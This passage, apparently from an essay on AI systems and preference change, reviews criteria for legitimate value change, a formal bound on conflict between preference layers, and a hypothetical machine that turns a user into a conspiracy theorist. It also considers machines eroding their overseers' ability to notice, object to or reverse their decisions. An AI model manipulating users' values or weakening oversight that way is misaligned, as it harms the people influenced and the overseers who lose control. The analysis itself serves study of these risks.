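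In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. They also draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change. A pupil who dislikes poetry may want to learn to like it, and a reader who enjoys outraged columns may not want to become someone who needs them. Asking people about these preferences in advance would settle many everyday cases. But a machine may be able to change these preferences too, and people often have none about changes they have never imagined.

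In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann instead judges a change in values by how it happens. A change is illegitimate to the extent that the person could not determine it for themselves or correct its course. By this criterion, coming to love history through a course you chose, while able to see the alternatives and drop out, is more legitimate than coming to love it because your feed gradually removed everything else. The criterion is useful because an outsider can check parts of it without deciding whether loving history is good. It is less convincing for irreversible changes. Becoming a parent is hard to undo, but the values of people who freely choose it have not been changed illegitimately.

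Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that designers should constrain it. One of their constraints concerns conflict between a person's layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values. If D_t measures how strongly the layers disagree at time t, the machine has to keep

Σ γᵗ · D_t ≤ ε,

where γ reduces the weight of later conflict and ε is the amount that designers will tolerate. Another constraint limits how much the person would object to what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end.

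A thorough conversion can satisfy both requirements. Once Bob has become a committed conspiracy theorist, his wants, plans and values may agree with one another better than before, and he may be glad it happened. Kanwal and Tran also want changes to be well grounded in fact and bounded against manipulation, and only these further requirements could rule out Bob's conversion. Applying them again requires deciding what counts as manipulation and measuring how far someone has moved.

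This pattern seems general. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) examines four strategies from the philosophical literature for keeping out illegitimate influence on values and finds none satisfactory by itself. Using several together is still worthwhile, since they fail in different cases. Bob's conversion would fail a test of whether it depended on the truth, and the care home residents could object that nobody had left them a way to live differently.

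For a machine that defers to people, the most important changes to rule out are those that make its overseers less able to find out what it is doing, disagree with it or reverse a decision. Overseers whose tastes have changed can still notice a mistake and object to it, unless they have also lost the skill or standing to do so. People can apply this rule without deciding which tastes are best, but they must decide which abilities matter and how to test them, and they may need the machine's advice to do so.
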